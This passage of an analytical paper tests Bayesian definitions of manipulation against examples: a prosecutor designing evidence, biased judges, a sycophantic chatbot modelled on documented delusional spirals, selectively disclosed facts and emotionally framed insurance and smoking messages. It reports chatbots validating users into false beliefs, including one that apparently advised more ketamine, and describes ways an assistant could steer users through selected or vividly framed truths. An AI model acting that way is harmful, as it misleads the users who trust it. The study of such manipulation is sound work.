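The limit is an average over all the types of sender that the listener thinks possible. Suppose the listener correctly believes that 999 in 1,000 assistants always tell the truth and that the remaining one says "yes" to everything. After a "yes", the listener is 99.9% confident that the claim is true. Anyone who asks the bad assistant about a false claim will therefore be misled every time, but the limit still holds because few people meet that assistant.

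If one assistant in ten says "yes" to everything and the listener still believes only one in 1,000 does, then 10% of false claims produce near-certainty, and the limit no longer applies. This listener's model is misspecified, as is that of someone who mistakes a sycophantic chatbot for an impartial one. Sometimes the sender can supply the model. In *Strategic Interpretations*, Eliaz, Spiegler and Thysen study senders who influence how the listener interprets their messages, and de Clippel and Zhang note that this sometimes makes full persuasion possible.

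A listener who never changes their mind also has all these guarantees, but learns nothing. If that listener were the standard, every successful argument would count as manipulation. A Bayesian listener has the same guarantees, and no other way of responding to a message has a higher expected payoff, given the same prior and likelihoods.

### The prosecutor who steers a perfect judge

Even with these guarantees, a sender can still influence a Bayesian listener considerably. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow show this with a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants to reach the correct verdict. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but the law requires him to report the full result. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed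 the investigation, and why.

Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. With a perfectly accurate one, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it reports "guilty" for 30 guilty people and 30 innocent ones, so a judge who hears "guilty" puts the probability of guilt at 50%. This leaves her indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and the model assumes that she convicts. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that only 30% are guilty.

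The prosecutor gains because the judge acquits at both 30% and 0%. He loses nothing by lowering her belief to 0% in 40 cases, and the martingale property then lets him raise it to 50% in the other 60. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this property is the only restriction on him, so he can produce any spread of beliefs that averages to the prior by choosing a suitable investigation. He also reaches the limit on false confidence. With a prior of 30% and a confidence level of 50%, the formula lets him mislead the judge in at most 3/7 of the cases where the defendant is innocent, and his investigation misleads her in exactly that fraction.

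The judge is no worse off, because she is right about 70 of the 100 defendants with or without the report. Without it, she acquits everyone, so she is right about the 70 innocent defendants and wrong about the 30 guilty ones. With it, she is right about the 30 guilty defendants and the 40 innocent ones she acquits, and wrong about the 30 innocent ones she convicts.

Under the Bayesian definition, the prosecutor has not manipulated her. She is the ideal listener, so the excess shift is zero.

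There is a good case for this verdict. The judge knows how the investigation works, and she would not change any of her decisions if she thought about them longer. If designing evidence to suit one's own side were manipulation even when the audience understood the design, much ordinary advocacy would be manipulation. It would also be unclear how the judge should protect herself, since she already reasons perfectly and the remedy would have to be a better investigation.

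However, Kamenica and Gentzkow describe the sender as "manipulating her action for his own benefit". The description fits the prosecutor, who could have run an investigation that made the judge right every time. His report is less informative than that, in Blackwell's sense, and she is right 30 percentage points less often as a result. She is unharmed only in comparison with getting no report. That comparison also leaves out the defendants, since the report leaves her accuracy unchanged but makes her convict innocent people instead of freeing guilty ones.

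The verdict also depends on the judge knowing the design. Kamenica and Gentzkow give cases where this is realistic, such as drug trials that researchers must register in advance, but a conversation with a chatbot has no such register. Chatbots can still learn this sort of persuasion. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) had language models try to change other models' opinions on debate topics by choosing what to reveal. Stronger models were more successful, and reinforcement learning made a small model comparably persuasive to large ones. Because the targets were models, the results are weaker evidence of how well the same tactics would work on people.

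It is reasonable to call the prosecutor "not manipulative", but this is a weak endorsement, good enough for someone everyone knows to be an advocate. Users of an AI assistant usually expect it to be on their side, so an assistant that ran the prosecutor's investigation on them would let them down even if it exploited no mistake. A developer therefore needs a separate rule about what the assistant must disclose.

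### What a sender gains from a biased listener

De Clippel and Zhang replace the judge with one whose belief is a fixed distortion of the correct belief. The prosecutor can still plan as if the judge were Bayesian, as long as he first works out what she will do for each possible correct belief.

Grether's rule is one of these systematic distortions. Suppose the judge neglects base rates, with α at 0.5 and β at 1, so that she starts from the square root of the prior odds. She convicts on weaker evidence, so the prosecutor can report "guilty" for 65% of the innocent and still have her convict. When she hears "guilty", she puts the probability of guilt at 50%, while an ideal listener would put it at 40%. She convicts 76% of defendants and reaches the right verdict in only 54% of cases, which is worse than if she had ignored the prosecutor.

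The prosecutor can also open with the empty message that Kobayashi analyses, which raises this judge's belief in the defendant's guilt from 30% to 40% before he has presented any evidence. He can then get her to convict at least 87% of defendants, and under this plan her verdicts are right 43% of the time. Kobayashi proves that, under mild conditions, a listener's rule must be "divisible" for timing never to make a difference. A rule is divisible if several pieces of evidence lead to the same belief whether they arrive together or one by one. Grether's rule is divisible only when α is 1.

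Correlation neglect, or treating copies of the same evidence as independent, is even worse. If ten witnesses repeat one laboratory result and the judge counts it ten times, the prosecutor wins a conviction 94% of the time. De Clippel and Zhang cite a proof by Levy and co-authors that a sender with enough correlated messages can get almost everything they want. Correlation neglect falls outside the class of systematic distortions because the judge's belief depends on how the prosecutor presents the evidence.

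Other mistakes help the judge. Suppose she moves only halfway from her prior to the correct belief. To get her to 50%, the prosecutor needs evidence that would take an ideal listener to 70%, so he can report "guilty" for only 18% of innocent defendants. She is then right 87% of the time, more often than an ideal listener would be.

| Judge | Innocent defendants she convicts | All defendants she convicts | How often she is right |
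|---|---|---|---|
| Hears no report | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| Hears a perfectly accurate report | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Bayesian | 43% | 60% | 70% |
| Neglects base rates | 65% | 76% | 54% |
| Neglects base rates, after an empty opening message | 81% | 87% | 43% |
| Counts one result ten times | 92% | 94% | 36% |
| Moves halfway | 18% | 43% | 87% |

De Clippel and Zhang find the same benefit in a model of shopping. A firm can persuade a Bayesian customer to buy a product that suits her badly by recommending it whether or not it is a good match. A customer biased against the product needs more convincing, so the firm has to recommend it only when the match is better. Up to a point, the bias therefore improves her purchases.

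*Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (Pan, Tambe and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that a listener who moves only part of the way to the correct belief is, on average, never worse off than with no persuasion. Averaged over the possible messages, this listener's belief equals the prior, as an ideal listener's does.

Listeners who underreact to a report come to no harm. Suppose a judge who moves only halfway to the correct belief acquits by default and switches to convicting after a report. Convicting looked worse than acquitting at her prior and looks at least as good at her new belief. The advantage of convicting grows steadily as her belief moves in that direction, and the correct belief lies further along, so convicting must be at least as good there too. The argument fails for a listener who overreacts, because that listener has gone past the correct belief and may convict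 when the correct belief still favors acquitting.

It also covers only one message before each decision. Suppose an investigation proves that a defendant is innocent. A Bayesian judge then puts the probability of guilt at 0%, and nothing the prosecutor says later can change her mind. The halfway judge only drops to 15%, so the prosecutor can run a second investigation and get her to convict about 3% of the people he has already proved innocent.

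A sender can exploit a listener's bias without knowing it in advance. In Pan and colleagues' model, the sender sees only what the listener does. One of their examples is an online marketplace that warns merchants about possible fraud, where some merchants take the warnings more seriously than others. The sender starts with evidence strong enough to persuade even a listener who is slow to update, then weakens it in small steps until the listener stops complying. The sender's total loss, relative to a sender who knew the bias from the start, grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of rounds, so it barely increases as the rounds continue.

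A listener can gain or lose when the sender learns how she updates her beliefs. In one example, the listener can take a safe action with a payoff of 0 or choose between two riskier ones. If she moves a fifth of the way to the correct belief, a sender who wrongly thinks she is Bayesian gives her evidence too weak to act on, and she gets 0. A sender who knows how she updates gives her stronger evidence, and she gets 0.33. If she moves a third of the way, the mistaken sender happens to give her more evidence than she needs, and she gets 0.30, while the informed sender gives her just enough, and she gets 0.25.

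*Inform and persuade* (2026) finds that better information can leave a biased person worse off even when the expert advising them is benevolent, although full disclosure is still the expert's best policy.

### When using a departure counts as exploiting it

The prosecutor who faces the halfway judge adapts his investigation to her bias by making the evidence stronger than he would need for a Bayesian. An ideal listener who heard the same report would put the probability of guilt at 70% and would also convict. His success doesn't depend on her mistake, so it would be odd to say that he exploited it. Exploiting a bias must therefore mean more than knowing about it and adapting to it.

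If a listener has only two options and moves only part of the way from their prior to the Bayesian posterior, any message that persuades them to leave their default would also have persuaded an ideal Bayesian listener. The comparison can be more complicated with three options, as another example from de Clippel and Zhang shows.

A manager is deciding whether to launch a new venture and whether to put Abe or Bob in charge. Abe, who wants the job, gathers the evidence. The venture is equally likely to be good or bad. With Abe in charge, it gains 1 if it is good and loses 2 if it is bad. Bob would increase both the gain and the loss, so the manager prefers him once she is more than 80% sure that the venture is good.

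If the manager is Bayesian, Abe's best plan is an investigation that leaves her belief at either 0% or exactly 80%, which gives him an expected payoff of 0.25. If she moves only nine-tenths of the way to the correct belief, he can be more accurate. His favourable report now justifies a belief of 83%, but she stops at 80% and still picks him. His expected payoff rises to 0.30, and she gains too, because his interests match hers whenever she picks him.

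An ideal listener who saw that report would have picked Bob. Abe got the job only because the manager updates too little, so the action version of the test counts this as manipulation. Yet the manager is better off than she would have been with no report, and better off than if she had been Bayesian and Abe had tailored his report to a Bayesian reader.

One response is that a sender exploits a departure from Bayesian updating only if the listener is worse off as a result. That would clear Abe, but it would also clear an assistant that used base-rate neglect to frighten a smoker into quitting, which many people would call manipulation even if the smoker lived longer. It would also make the developer the judge of whether its users are better off. Tarsney's objection that developers would put in their own opinions applies at least as much to opinions about what is good for people.

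It is better to read "exploits" as a "but for" test, under which influence is manipulative if it would have failed without the listener's departure from Bayesian updating. How much the listener lost, if anything, then affects how serious the manipulation was. Under this reading, Abe and the prosecutor in the base-rate judge example both count as manipulators, but the prosecutor's manipulation was more serious because it lowered the judge's accuracy by 16 points, while the manager lost nothing from Abe's.

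Under this reading, a rule against what Abe did would push him back to the less accurate investigation, which would leave the manager worse off. The problem arises because Abe wants the job. An assistant with no stake in whether she picks Abe or Bob could give her all the evidence and tell her that it justifies 83%.

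## True but selected facts that mislead a Bayesian listener

Bayes' rule protects a listener from being misled by selected facts only if the listener correctly understands how the speaker selects them, and most people have little idea how a chatbot chooses what to tell them. A listener who misunderstands the selection can apply the rule perfectly to a long series of true statements and still become almost certain of something false. Because this listener updates correctly, a definition based on departures from Bayesian updating might not count the influence as manipulation.

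### A chatbot that agrees with its user

In early 2025, an accountant named Eugene Torres started using a chatbot for office tasks. Within weeks he believed he was living in a false universe, and on the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) start from his case and almost 300 others documented by the Human Line Project. A common explanation for these cases is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and validate users. The researchers ask whether sycophancy could mislead even a user who reasons perfectly.

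They model a conversation about a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. Each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, drawn at random from her current belief. If she is 70% confident that vaccines are safe, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws some data points that bear on the question. It doesn't know the answer itself.
3. The chatbot chooses what to tell her. If it is being sycophantic in this round, it picks the claim that will most raise her confidence in the opinion she has just stated. Otherwise it picks a data point at random and reports it truthfully.
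4. The user updates by Bayes' rule, using her sender model.

Suppose vaccines are safe and the user starts out 50% confident that they are. The chatbot draws two data points in each of a conversation's 100 rounds. Each data point has a 2/5 chance of pointing towards danger if vaccines are safe and a 3/5 chance if they are dangerous, so the likelihood ratio is 1.5. Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each of eleven levels of sycophancy, from 0% to 100% of replies, and counted how often the user became at least 99% confident that vaccines are dangerous.

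The naive user assumes that the chatbot always reports a random data point truthfully. Each claim multiplies her odds by 1.5, up or down, so she becomes 99% confident that vaccines are dangerous after hearing 12 more claims for danger than for safety. This happens in fewer than 1% of conversations with an impartial chatbot, but in half of conversations with one that is always sycophantic and can invent data. The sycophantic chatbot's claims contain no information about vaccines because they only repeat the user's own opinion, which she then treats as evidence. She is therefore as likely to become certain of the falsehood as of the truth.

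Invented data can mislead people without any sycophancy. To separate the two effects, the simulations included a chatbot that made up claims at random, regardless of what the user had said. It misled fewer naive users than the sycophantic chatbot did at every level above zero.

A chatbot that can report only true data does less damage, but the rate still rises with sycophancy, and the rise is statistically significant even when only one reply in ten is sycophantic. In the model, when the user says that vaccines are dangerous, a fully sycophantic chatbot can report a fact that supports her if at least one of its two data points does, and the chance of that is 64%. When she says that they are safe, the chance is 84%. If she is 50% confident that they are dangerous, the two cases average out, and she hears evidence for danger 40% of the time, the same as from an impartial chatbot.

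But as she becomes more confident that vaccines are dangerous, she says so more often, and the chatbot more often selects facts that support her view. Above about 71% confidence, most of the true facts she hears support the falsehood. She passes that point once she has heard three more facts suggesting danger than safety. These numbers give her about a 15% chance of eventually reaching 99% confidence.

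An informed user knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic, but not how often. She starts by treating every rate of sycophancy as equally likely, then estimates the rate and the truth about vaccines together. If the replies keep agreeing with her, she trusts them less, which protects her well but not completely.

| User | Chatbot | How often the user reaches 99% confidence in the falsehood |
|---|---|---|
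| Naive | Can invent data | Rises with sycophancy, from under 1% to 50% |
| Naive | Reports only true data | Lower, but still rises with sycophancy |
| Informed | Can invent data | Below 1.5% at every level; above the impartial chatbot's rate when 10% to 50% of replies are sycophantic |
| Informed | Reports only true data | Below 1.5% at every level; above the impartial chatbot's rate from 20% upwards |

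Informed users soon notice when a chatbot invents data and agrees with nearly everything, so such a chatbot misleads fewer of them than a moderately sycophantic one does. A chatbot that presents only true facts misleads more informed users than one that invents data. Chandra and colleagues suspect this is because sycophancy is harder to detect in a selection of true facts.

### What "ideal" means here

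The paper's title calls these users ideal Bayesians, but that only partly describes the naive user. She applies Bayes' rule correctly, but to a false model of the sender, so she is a misspecified listener. Whether the chatbot has manipulated her depends on whether the ideal listener shares her false model.

Suppose she tells a fully sycophantic, fact-only chatbot 25 times in a row that vaccines are dangerous. It finds a true fact supporting her claim in 16 rounds, which is the expected number, and has to report a fact against it in the other 9. She has heard seven more facts for danger than against, so she multiplies her odds by 1.5 seven times and reaches about 94% confidence that vaccines are dangerous.

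An ideal listener who knows how the chatbot chooses its facts would weigh them differently. The chatbot can find a supporting fact 84% of the time if vaccines are dangerous and 64% of the time if they are safe, so a supporting fact has a likelihood ratio of only 1.3. It reports an opposing fact only when both data points oppose her view, which happens 16% of the time if vaccines are dangerous and 36% of the time if they are safe, so each opposing fact divides the odds of danger by 2.25. After the same 25 facts, this listener is only 5% confident that vaccines are dangerous.

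| Ideal listener's sender model | Its belief that vaccines are dangerous | Excess shift |
|---|---|---|
| Always impartial, as the naive user assumes | 94.5% | 0 points |
| Sycophantic at an unknown level, all levels equally likely | 54.7% | 39.8 points |
| Always sycophantic, which is the truth | 5.0% | 89.5 points |

The chatbot's messages and the user's final belief are the same in every row. With the naive user's sender model, the chatbot does not count as manipulative under the definition, even though it has made her almost certain of a falsehood. With the true sender model, the excess shift is about as large as possible.

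The mechanism version of the test misses this chatbot even with the true sender model. The chatbot reports a supporting fact because that will raise the user's confidence in what she said. The same fact would raise the confidence of a listener who knew about the selection, by a factor of 1.3 instead of 1.5, so the chatbot would have no reason to send a different message. The user's false model affects how much her confidence rises but not which fact the chatbot picks, so a developer worried about sycophancy should use the distance or action version.

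Chandra and colleagues conclude that we should not blame these spirals on users' lazy or irrational thinking. Their naive user supports this, because her only error is a false belief about a machine whose workings she can't see. They also describe their ideal users as an upper bound on how robust we can expect humans to be. That seems too strong, because someone who never changes their mind is immune to the chatbot.

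### Informed users and the 1-in-99 limit

A Bayesian who starts at even odds and correctly models how the sender chooses its messages has at most a 1-in-99 chance of ever becoming 99% confident in a falsehood. The naive users model the chatbot incorrectly, so this limit doesn't apply to them, and half of them reach that confidence in a falsehood when the chatbot invents data and always agrees.

The informed user has a correct model, so the limit of about 1.01% applies to her average rate over all the levels of sycophancy she considered equally likely. Her rate at a single level could be 1.5% if the rates at other levels were low enough. The simulations show that sycophancy can raise the rate above the rate with an impartial chatbot while staying within the limit.

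Under the Bayesian definition, this chatbot doesn't manipulate informed users. They are ideal listeners, so their excess shift is zero, as it was for the judge whom the prosecutor steered. They would still be better off with an impartial chatbot. The difference is small in any one conversation, but Chandra and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pointing out that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people. Chandra and colleagues also cite Fanous and co-authors, who in 2025 measured sycophancy in 50% to 70% of leading models' replies. A rule against manipulation would not fully prevent this harm, so the developer also needs to limit sycophancy directly.

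### Accurate beliefs and a worse choice

Selecting facts can't be manipulation in itself, because every explanation requires it. In the forum post *How much can value learning be disentangled*, Stuart Armstrong points out that a well-meaning AI explaining something to a less intelligent person would simplify, leave things out and emphasise whatever helped the person understand. A clever manipulator would do the same. Armstrong adds that an AI could manipulate someone just by choosing the order of the facts, even while telling them the whole truth. The only difference Armstrong can find between manipulation and explanation is whether the person ends up with a better understanding.

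In a reply to the post, a commenter who appears to be the AI researcher David Krueger argues that a better understanding doesn't rule out manipulation. The example is a two-armed bandit, a standard problem in which the listener must choose between two slot machines with unknown average payouts. He believes that the first machine pays 1 on average and the second pays 2, but the true averages are 1/2 and 2/3. He overestimates both but correctly prefers the second.

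Now somebody shows him honest records of the second machine's payouts and nothing about the first. After enough records, he correctly believes that the second machine pays about 2/3. He still thinks that the first pays 1, so he switches to the first and loses 1/6 per play, even though his beliefs are more accurate than before. Each of his initial estimates has a standard deviation of 1, and if single payouts have the same standard deviation, records of four average payouts are enough to make him switch.

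This is compatible with the rule that free information does no harm, because that rule is about what the listener can expect beforehand. Before he sees any records, he thinks there is a 16% chance that the second machine pays less than 1. If it does, he will switch, and he expects to gain about 0.5 per play. He therefore expects to gain about 0.08 per play overall from learning the second machine's true average. In this case he loses because the first machine is also worse than he thought.

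If the records came from a disinterested friend who knew nothing about the first machine, he was just unlucky. Krueger thinks it should count as manipulation if somebody did this to him intentionally. Suppose the owner of the first machine knows both averages and shows him the second machine's records to get his business. Under the Bayesian definition, whether this is manipulation again depends on what the ideal listener assumes about the sender. An ideal listener who believed the owner was a disinterested friend would switch too, so no version of the test would count this as manipulation.

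Suppose the owner publishes the first machine's records whenever it pays more than people expect and hides them otherwise. An ideal listener who knew this would infer from the missing records that the machine pays less than 1, lower his estimate to about 0.2, and stay with the second machine. The real listener switched, so under the action version the owner has manipulated him.

A simpler definition, which would call any true statement manipulative if it leaves the listener worse off, seems too broad. Later in the same discussion, Krueger passes on Mati Roy's counterexample of telling someone something true and informative that only makes them sadder, which is unkind but doesn't seem manipulative.

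### Leaving out a fact for the listener's own good

The owner of the slot machine has a selfish motive. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, considers people who leave facts out with better intentions. Anna and Bob are discussing the ethics of abortion. Anna is strongly pro-choice, and she knows some facts about fetal development that Bob would probably count against her position. She thinks that he would be wrong to do so, and she doesn't mention them. Breakey calls this rational manipulation and defines it by five conditions:

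1. The speaker aims to persuade the listener of a thesis.
2. The speaker sincerely believes that the thesis is true and that reason supports it.
3. The speaker knows of some accurate information that the listener might take as important evidence against the thesis.
4. The speaker deliberately leaves it out, for fear that it would mislead the listener.
5. The listener has no compelling reason to expect the speaker to do this.

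Breakey's fifth condition, "innocent expectations", concerns the listener's model of the speaker. It matters because people also learn from what a speaker doesn't mention.

Suppose a doctor recommends a treatment, and the patient starts out 50% confident that it is right for her. The chance that the doctor knows of a worrying study is 30% if the treatment is right for her and 90% if it is wrong. A frank doctor always mentions such a study, so a frank doctor's silence is seven times as likely if the treatment is right (70% versus 10%). Some doctors never mention worrying studies, so their silence is no evidence about whether the treatment is right.

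Now suppose that 19 in 20 doctors are frank and the rest hide studies, and that the patient knows this but can't tell which kind she has. When her doctor mentions no study, she becomes 83% confident in the treatment, as she should given what she knows. But her doctor does hide studies, and an ideal listener who knew this would stay at 50%, so the excess shift is 33 points. An ideal listener who knew only what the patient knows would share her sensible but mistaken trust. The excess shift would then be zero, and the definition would miss exactly the cases that meet Breakey's fifth condition.

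Breakey lists four ways a listener can come to expect omissions. A court tells jurors that its rules exclude certain evidence, such as a defendant's past misconduct. Politicians and salespeople have a known duty to argue for one side. Some arguments are so openly hostile that nobody would expect help from an opponent. A listener can also expect a scientist not to raise pseudoscientific objections. In each case, a sensible listener infers less from silence, and Breakey doesn't count the omission as rational manipulation.

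Many roles are less clear. A doctor has to focus on the medical evidence but also obtain informed consent, so the patient may reasonably expect to hear anything that would matter to her. If your best friend sells cars, you may expect honest advice about buying one, while your friend expects you to take the job into account. Breakey thinks rational manipulation is possible wherever expectations conflict like this.

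The conditions allow ordinary editing. A speaker who has time for only the strongest points, or who puts them first, is not a rational manipulator, but one who hides an awkward fact in the fine print is. Omitting a fact is also harmless if the listener already knows it, since he can bring it up himself.

Anna's motive is a further difficulty for the Bayesian definition. She keeps the facts from Bob because she expects him to give them too much weight. If she is right about him, she is preventing a departure from Bayesian updating, and it would be odd to say she exploited one. Breakey argues that she still wrongs Bob, because he hasn't agreed to let her filter the evidence and she has put her judgement in place of his on a question he is entitled to decide. She may also be wrong about the facts, and Bob can't correct her if she hides them. Even if she is right, Bob could abandon his new belief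 when he learns what she left out. A definition that compares degrees of belief doesn't cover most of these complaints, so a developer who agrees with Breakey would need a separate rule about withholding relevant facts.

### Requiring a correct sender model

A defender of the definition can reply that the ideal listener should always know how the particular sender selects messages. The sycophantic chatbot, the owner of the slot machine and the secretive doctor would then all produce an excess shift, so the definition would cover them.

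Economic theory gives this reply some support, because a listener who allows for selection is much harder to exploit. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, study a sender who publicly commits to one experiment but can secretly run more and disclose only some of the results. If the listener is uncertain enough about how many extra experiments the sender can run, and the sender would be tempted to pick among the results, the sender does worse than if they could not pick at all. If either condition fails, the sender can sometimes avoid this loss. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) describes cases where a sender who chooses what to disclose does exactly as well as one who must report everything. The listener allows for the choice and responds to a sender who discloses nothing with the action that sender likes least.

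A correct model of the sender may not protect a listener when the sender also explains the data. In *Causal Persuasion* (2026), the sender chooses which variables the listener sees and can combine accurate data with a false account of what causes what. For example, a gym could truthfully show that its members have fewer heart attacks than other local people, omit that its members are younger, and credit its exercise classes. A listener who accepted this explanation could update on the figures perfectly and still overrate the classes. The paper cites experiments by Aina and Schneider in which many people relied only on the explanation that best fitted the data. To avoid this error, the ideal listener must at least consider other explanations, including ones that involve variables it hasn't seen.

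The main problem with the defender's reply is that it counts ordinary trust as a departure from Bayesian updating. The patient was right to trust a doctor when 19 in 20 deserve it, and she adjusted her belief by the correct amount. Saying that the doctor succeeded only because the patient "does not update as a Bayesian would" wrongly blames her reasoning. The definition should instead require that the influence would have failed on a Bayesian who knew how the sender chose the message. Most successful lies would then count as manipulation too, because a listener who knew that the speaker was lying would not believe them. Many people would accept that result, but the definition would no longer be only about flaws in human reasoning.

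Under this reply, people who haven't selected any facts can also count as manipulators. Suppose the man buying the used car believes that the mechanic wrongly flags only 5% of sound gearboxes, when the real figure is 15%. A bad report raises his estimate of the probability that the gearbox is faulty from 20% to 82%, while an ideal listener who knows the mechanic's record would raise it only to 60%. The honest mechanic has produced an excess shift of 22 points because his customer overestimates his accuracy.

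Breakey's fifth condition suggests a way to limit this problem. A listener's misplaced trust could count against a sender only if the sender's practice differs from what the listener has good reason to expect, and the sender could have corrected the impression but didn't. The mechanic would not be at fault if he printed his error rate on the report. The doctor would have to mention the worrying study, or at least say that he leaves some studies out.

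For a chatbot, a printed warning is probably not enough. Torres and Allan Brooks, who had come to believe that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery, both eventually suspected that their chatbots were sycophantic but kept spiralling. Chandra and colleagues also cite studies in which some people who noticed the sycophancy became more sceptical, while others accepted or even liked it. A developer who relies on a warning should therefore measure the excess shift again in people who have read it.

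## Judging emotional appeals and framing

An assistant can change someone's decision without inventing or hiding facts. It can show a picture of a diseased lung to a smoker who already knows the risk, or tell a patient that 90% of people survive an operation rather than that 10% die. A verifier can't judge these cases just by knowing how the assistant selects its facts, because the facts are the same either way. The verifier also has to work out how the feeling or the wording affected the listener.

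### Four questions about an emotional appeal

A ban on emotional appeals would rule out too much. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle points out that graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, or of texting while driving, aren't obviously manipulative even when they tell people nothing new. He also doubts that every appeal to the Golden Rule is manipulative. Such appeals ask people to imagine being on the receiving end of their own actions, and may rely more on feelings than on facts.

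The Bayesian definition suggests four questions about an appeal of this kind:

1. Does the feeling carry evidence? If it does, an ideal listener would respond to it too, and the verifier needs its likelihood ratio.
2. Does it make the person take account of evidence they already had but were neglecting? If so, it may bring them closer to the ideal listener.
3. Does it push their belief further than the evidence supports? This produces an excess shift.
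4. Does it change what they want? Bayes' rule applies only to beliefs, so the developer needs another rule for this.

A single appeal can do several of these things at once, so the verifier should ask all four questions.

A feeling can be good evidence. Suppose a mountain guide's voice shakes as she tells a walker to turn back. If guides sound frightened on 60% of dangerous days and 10% of safe ones, her fear has a likelihood ratio of 6. A walker who thought there was a 20% chance of danger should now think there is a 60% chance. But a chatbot might use the same alarmed wording about every route, which would give the wording a ratio of 1. A user who also starts at 20% and reads the wording as they would a guide's fear ends up at 60%, while an ideal listener who knows how the chatbot writes stays at 20%.

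A shocking picture can also teach people something. *The effectiveness of graphic health warnings on tobacco products*, a review of many studies, includes one on an Australian warning that smoking causes blindness. After the warning appeared, Australian smokers were more likely to say they knew this. An ideal listener who hadn't known it would also have learned it from the warning.

### A dry table and a vivid story

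Suppose a homeowner thinks there is a 50% chance her house is at risk of flooding. An insurance company's assistant has records of past floods on her street that are nine times as likely if her house is at risk as if it isn't. An ideal listener who saw the records would move from odds of 1 to 1 to odds of 9 to 1, or 90%. The company's policy is worth buying if the chance is above 80%.

If the assistant shows her the records in a table, her confidence reaches only 70% and she doesn't buy the policy. If it gives her the same records in a former resident's account of water coming up the stairs, her confidence reaches 88% and she buys it.

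The story's emotional force led her to buy the policy, but the story also left her closer to the ideal listener than the table did. Her excess shift is −2 points after the story and −20 after the table, so the distance version of the test doesn't count the story as manipulation. The action version doesn't either, whatever the policy costs, because her belief is lower than the ideal listener's and so can't reach a threshold that his falls short of.

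The mechanism version is less clear. Suppose the assistant would have sent an ideal listener the table because it is shorter, but sent the homeowner the story because she pays too little attention to tables. Its choice then depended on her mistake. But the story contains the same records, so it would have worked on an ideal listener too, and the assistant would have switched to the table only to save time. This isn't manipulation under the mechanism version, as long as that version takes the reason for switching into account.

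Now suppose the local council sent her the table a month ago, and she has been at 70% ever since. The assistant tells her the story, which contains nothing new, and she moves to 88%. An ideal listener would have been at 90% for a month, so the assistant would have gained nothing by telling him the story. The story works only because she underrated the table, so the mechanism version counts it as manipulation.

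In this case the distance version's result depends on when the verifier records the prior. If the verifier uses the 70% she held before the conversation, the story produced an excess shift of 18 points, because an ideal listener who starts at 70% and hears nothing new stays there. The excess is −2 points if the verifier uses the 50% she held before the council wrote to her.

The earlier starting point seems better. In *Nudges in a post-truth world*, the philosopher Neil Levy calls interventions "nudges to reason" when they change people's minds by making them more responsive to genuine evidence, and the story is a good example. Levy recognises that critics may still object that these nudges take advantage of the way human minds happen to work. But a teacher who chooses a memorable example does the same. If the listener ends up believing roughly what her evidence supports, it is hard to see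 what the sender has exploited.

Measuring from the earlier point gives developers an excuse, since anyone who frightens a customer can claim to be correcting the customer's neglect of evidence. A developer who relies on this defence should have to name the neglected evidence, show that the customer had it, and estimate its likelihood ratio before sending the message. A more frightening story might take the homeowner to 97%, which is 7 points too high. Her odds would then be about 3.6 times what the evidence warrants.

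The assistant could also be selective about when it tells stories. Suppose that for half of its customers the records point the other way, being nine times as likely if the house is safe as if it is unsafe. An ideal listener would drop from 50% to 10%. The assistant shows these customers a plain table, which they underrate as usual, so they drop only to 30%.

| What the assistant sends | Customer's belief that the house is at risk | Ideal listener's belief | Excess shift |
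|---|---|---|---|
| Records showing risk, in a table | 70% | 90% | −20 points |
| Records showing risk, in a vivid story | 88% | 90% | −2 points |
| Records showing risk, in a more frightening story | 97% | 90% | +7 points |
| Records showing safety, in a table | 30% | 10% | +20 points |

The dullest message in the table produces the largest excess shift, so a verifier who looked only for emotional language would inspect the wrong messages. If the policy is cheap enough to be worth buying at any probability above 20%, customers with safe houses will buy it even though an ideal listener would not. An assistant that uses the vivid story for bad news and the plain table for good news leaves its customers with an average estimate of 59%, although the evidence supports 50%.

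### Graphic warnings that add no information

*Pictorial cigarette pack warnings*, a meta-analysis of experiments from several countries, found that pictorial warnings did better than text warnings on 12 of the 17 outcomes it examined. They held attention better, caused stronger emotional and cognitive reactions, and did more to increase smokers' intentions to quit. In *Graphic Warning Labels Elicit Affective and Thoughtful Responses from Smokers*, Evans, Peters and colleagues (2015) report a randomised trial in which smokers used packs with either graphic or text-only warnings for four weeks. They found that the graphic warnings made smokers think as well as feel.

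These findings make it unlikely that the pictures simply stop people from reasoning. But they don't show whether smokers ended up with more accurate beliefs, and an intention to quit could come from an accurate belief, an exaggerated one or a new desire.

Suppose the evidence a smoker has already seen supports a 30% chance that she will get a serious disease, but she thinks the chance is 15%. If a picture raises her estimate to 25%, it has partly corrected her underestimate. If the picture raises her estimate to 45%, she is as far off as before, but now her estimate is too high. Another smoker with the same evidence may have started at 40%, and any picture that frightens him further makes his estimate less accurate.

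The same picture goes on every pack, so it may correct one smoker's belief and distort another's. The verifier needs to measure how many smokers end up overestimating the risk, and by how much. An AI system could in principle do better, because it can ask each smoker what they believe before deciding whether a picture would help. But it could also use the answers to find the people who are easiest to frighten.

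### When an appeal changes what somebody wants

A picture might also make a smoker dread the disease more without changing her beliefs. Suppose she correctly thinks she has a 15% chance of getting it. Before she saw the picture, quitting was worth the trouble to her only if the chance was above 20%. Now it is worth the trouble at anything above 10%, so she quits.

Her belief hasn't changed, so there is no excess shift. Under the action version, the picture is manipulative if the ideal listener has her old desires and so would go on smoking, but not if the ideal listener has her new desires and so would quit too.

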